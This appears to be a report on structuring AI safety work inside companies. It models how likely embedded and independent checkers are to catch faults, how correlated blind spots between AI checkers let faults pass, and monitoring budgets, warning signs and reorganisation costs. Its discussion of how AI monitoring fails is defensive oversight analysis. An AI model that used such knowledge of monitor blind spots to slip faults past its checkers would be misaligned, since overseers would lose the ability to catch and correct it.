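Suppose the company promises its long-horizon researchers 5 million chip-hours a quarter. It also uses 40 million chip-hours on training and internal AI agents that need monitoring. If monitoring takes 20% of that, the figure Constantin gave for OpenAI, it adds 8 million chip-hours, for a total safety budget of 13 million.

If training and internal use double, monitoring will need 16 million chip-hours, more than the whole safety budget. Research would then get nothing, although nobody had decided to cut it. The company can avoid this by keeping two budgets, with a fixed number of chip-hours for research and an amount for monitoring that rises with training and internal use.

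### Comparing checkers by three chances

Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, quote a widely used definition from 1981, in which the quality of an audit is the joint probability that the auditor finds a breach and reports it. For a safety checker, a third chance matters too, so the chance that a fault leads to a changed decision is

chance of finding it × chance of reporting it once found × chance that the report changes the decision.

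With invented figures, embedded and independent checkers might compare like this:

| Checker | Finds | Reports | Changes the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |

These figures assume that embedded checkers find more and persuade better, while independent ones report more freely.

A small change reverses the ranking. If embedded staff become more afraid and report only 40% of what they find, their result falls to 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.26. If the company instead gives independent checkers a release gate and managers act on 75% of their reports, the checkers' result rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.34. Two companies can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about embedding.

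How likely staff are to report a problem can change within a week. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", because conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier could now get someone fired. They have an obvious interest in how people see their case, and OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. But staff who cannot tell what is allowed will report less, whether or not the dismissals were fair.

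The calculation also supports having checkers sit with the builders but work under an outside manager. Suppose this raises their chance of reporting a fault from 0.5 to 0.8 but makes colleagues a little wary, so that the chances of finding a fault and of persuading others each fall from 0.8 to 0.7. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.39, which is better than for either checker in the table. Nobody has measured these chances at an AI company. A company could estimate the chance of finding a fault by planting known faults in a test model and counting how many its checkers find.

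The formula ignores false alarms. A checker who objected to everything would find and report every fault, but managers would probably stop listening.

### Using both, and the problem of shared blind spots

If a company uses both kinds of checker and their failures are independent, about half of all faults get past both (0.68 × 0.73 ≈ 0.50). The pair therefore changes the decision on about half of faults, compared with 32% for the embedded checkers alone.

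The two checkers' failures are probably related, because the checkers may have studied the same papers and use the same tests. If their blind spots were unrelated, both would miss 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of faults. If the independent checker finds only faults that the embedded one also finds, both miss 20%. The combined score falls only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48, because the independent checker still reports many faults that the embedded one finds but doesn't report. But better pay or reporting lines can't help with a fault that nobody has seen. In the worst case, the independent checker reports no fault that the embedded one doesn't also report, so it adds nothing and the combined score is 0.32.

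Shared blind spots matter more as checkers rely on AI models to read test results. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of independence, which is lacking if the checker and the system under test share a model, training data, tools or guardrails. If two checkers miss faults with probabilities p and q, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

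chance that both miss = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Suppose each of two AI checkers misses 30% of faults. If their misses are uncorrelated, 9% of faults get past both. That share rises to about 14% with a correlation of 0.25 and about 25% with a correlation of 0.77, which is hardly better than using one checker.

Both of those correlations come from real models, although on tasks other than safety checks. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had 15 models with publicly available weights judge the same claims, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors. Replacing the models' written answers with probes of their internal activity reduced the share of false claims that two models wrongly agreed on from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers, so the reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy.

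*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the higher figure, 0.77, for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The typical range it gives for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

Buying the second checker's model from another developer helps, but only to a limited extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A company that wants two separate checks should therefore vary the people and methods as well, for example by having one team read a random sample of conversations without AI help.

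### What changes in a company of 15 people

Most of this arrangement makes no sense for a company with 15 employees that sells one product running on a model rented from a larger developer. It has no training runs to watch, and it can't spare people for long-term research, so it should use what others publish. It still has to build safeguards, test the product and respond to incidents.

One engineer can be the safety lead, perhaps for half the week, with permission to change any part of the product and delay a release. In a company this small, the safety lead can easily see everyone's work, but it is hard to find a checker who doesn't depend on the founder. *Who Audits Whom* grades checkers by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by a second team in the same reporting line, and then a separate organisation that the audited company pays. In the highest grade, another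 party appoints and pays the checker, who has enforceable rights of access.

In a company of 15, everyone ultimately reports to the same founder, so a second internal team would add little. The company can instead pay for an outside test before each major release. It gets closer to the highest grade if an investor or a large customer chooses and pays the tester, and the contract guarantees access to the product's code and records.

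An outside test gives less protection against a founder who hides things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes from the experience of other industries that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, unless auditors get unusually deep access and liars face strong penalties. The safety lead should therefore be able to write to a director without going through the founder.

The arrangement will need to change when the company adds a second product group, when the founder no longer reads every incident report, or when the company starts training its own models.

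### Five warning signs

Central and embedded teams tend to fail in different ways, so a company should start collecting a few figures when it sets up either one. The thresholds in this table are judgements, and a company's own earlier figures are a better comparison if it has them.

| Sign | What to measure | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Promised computing power does not arrive | Chip-hours delivered as a share of those promised; below 80% for two quarters | A central team that has to ask others for chips |
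| Product requests fill the agenda | Share of long-horizon researchers' time spent on them; above 25% | Research inside a product group, or a central team that cannot refuse |
| No finding has changed a launch in a year | Serious findings, and the decision that followed each | Embedded checkers if they report none; separate checkers if managers reject them |
| Fixes take longer | Days from finding to fix, and findings still open | A central team that depends on other groups to make repairs |
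| Safety staff leave | Departures compared with the rest of the company, and reasons given | Often the company's leadership more than its structure |

OpenAI's Superalignment team showed the first sign. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team of about 25 got its chips from the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Most of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage worsened after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and then stopped working with the team. They said the team had lost its only member with enough influence to argue for chips, but another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

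Tech Brew cites a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI later told US senators that it had meant the pledge for safety work across the company, not for one team.

For the third sign, the company should count changed launches, but also problems that embedded staff fixed without an argument and decisions about internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such decision, about a model trained to work on long tasks. Limited use by staff revealed failures that the existing pre-release evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

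Delays can look shorter than they are if managers count only finished repairs. Suppose a team reports ten faults, and the company fixes six in five days each but leaves four open for two months. The average time for finished repairs is five days, but 40% of the faults are still open. Repairs may also slow down for a good reason, such as harder problems.

Departures are a noisy measure in small teams. If 15% of a company's staff leave in a year, a typical team of 20 loses three people, so losing four means little. It is a much stronger warning if all four say that nobody acted on their findings. Kahn's account suggests that losing one senior sponsor can matter more than several other resignations.

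People can manipulate any of these figures once managers reward good results, for instance by reporting trivial faults that are quick to fix. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends combining standard evidence with professional judgement so that audits don't become box-ticking. In the imaginary company, the auditors would read a sample of the findings behind the figures each year.

### What a reorganisation costs

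Suppose the imaginary company moves 60 safety staff to new managers, and each loses a fifth of their working time for three months while they learn who decides what. The company loses 60 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 3 person-years. If the new structure then makes those people 5% more effective, the company gains 3 person-years every year, so it recovers the lost time about 15 months after the move. A company that reorganises every 12 months loses more than it gains, even if each new structure is better than the last.

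OpenAI may have had this problem. It has had three heads of safety systems since 2024, including Saachi Jain as interim head, in addition to the two moves under a research lead that TNW counted. According to TNW, the Financial Times reported that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff.

Reorganizing causes some problems that don't appear in a count of working hours. An engineer who had promised to repair a monitor may move to another group, and the monitor's new owner may never hear of the promise. Managers also find it harder to judge the new structure, because the figures from before and after the move cover different teams.

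A flawed structure is therefore often worth keeping if changing one setting would correct the flaw. Evaluators who fear their manager can stay in their group while someone else decides their pay and promotion. Researchers who lack chips need a guaranteed quota more than a new department. A company should also delay reorganizing if it is in the middle of a major training run, or if nobody can say which of the warning signs the move is meant to improve. And if top management puts launches first, as Jan Leike and David Robinson said of OpenAI, safety staff will face the same priorities whichever team they are in.

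If a manager has suppressed a serious finding, the checkers need a new manager immediately. For a larger move, the company can keep the old checks running through one more release while the new team starts work. Before anyone changes manager, the company should list every open finding and unkept promise, and name who will be responsible for each one afterwards.
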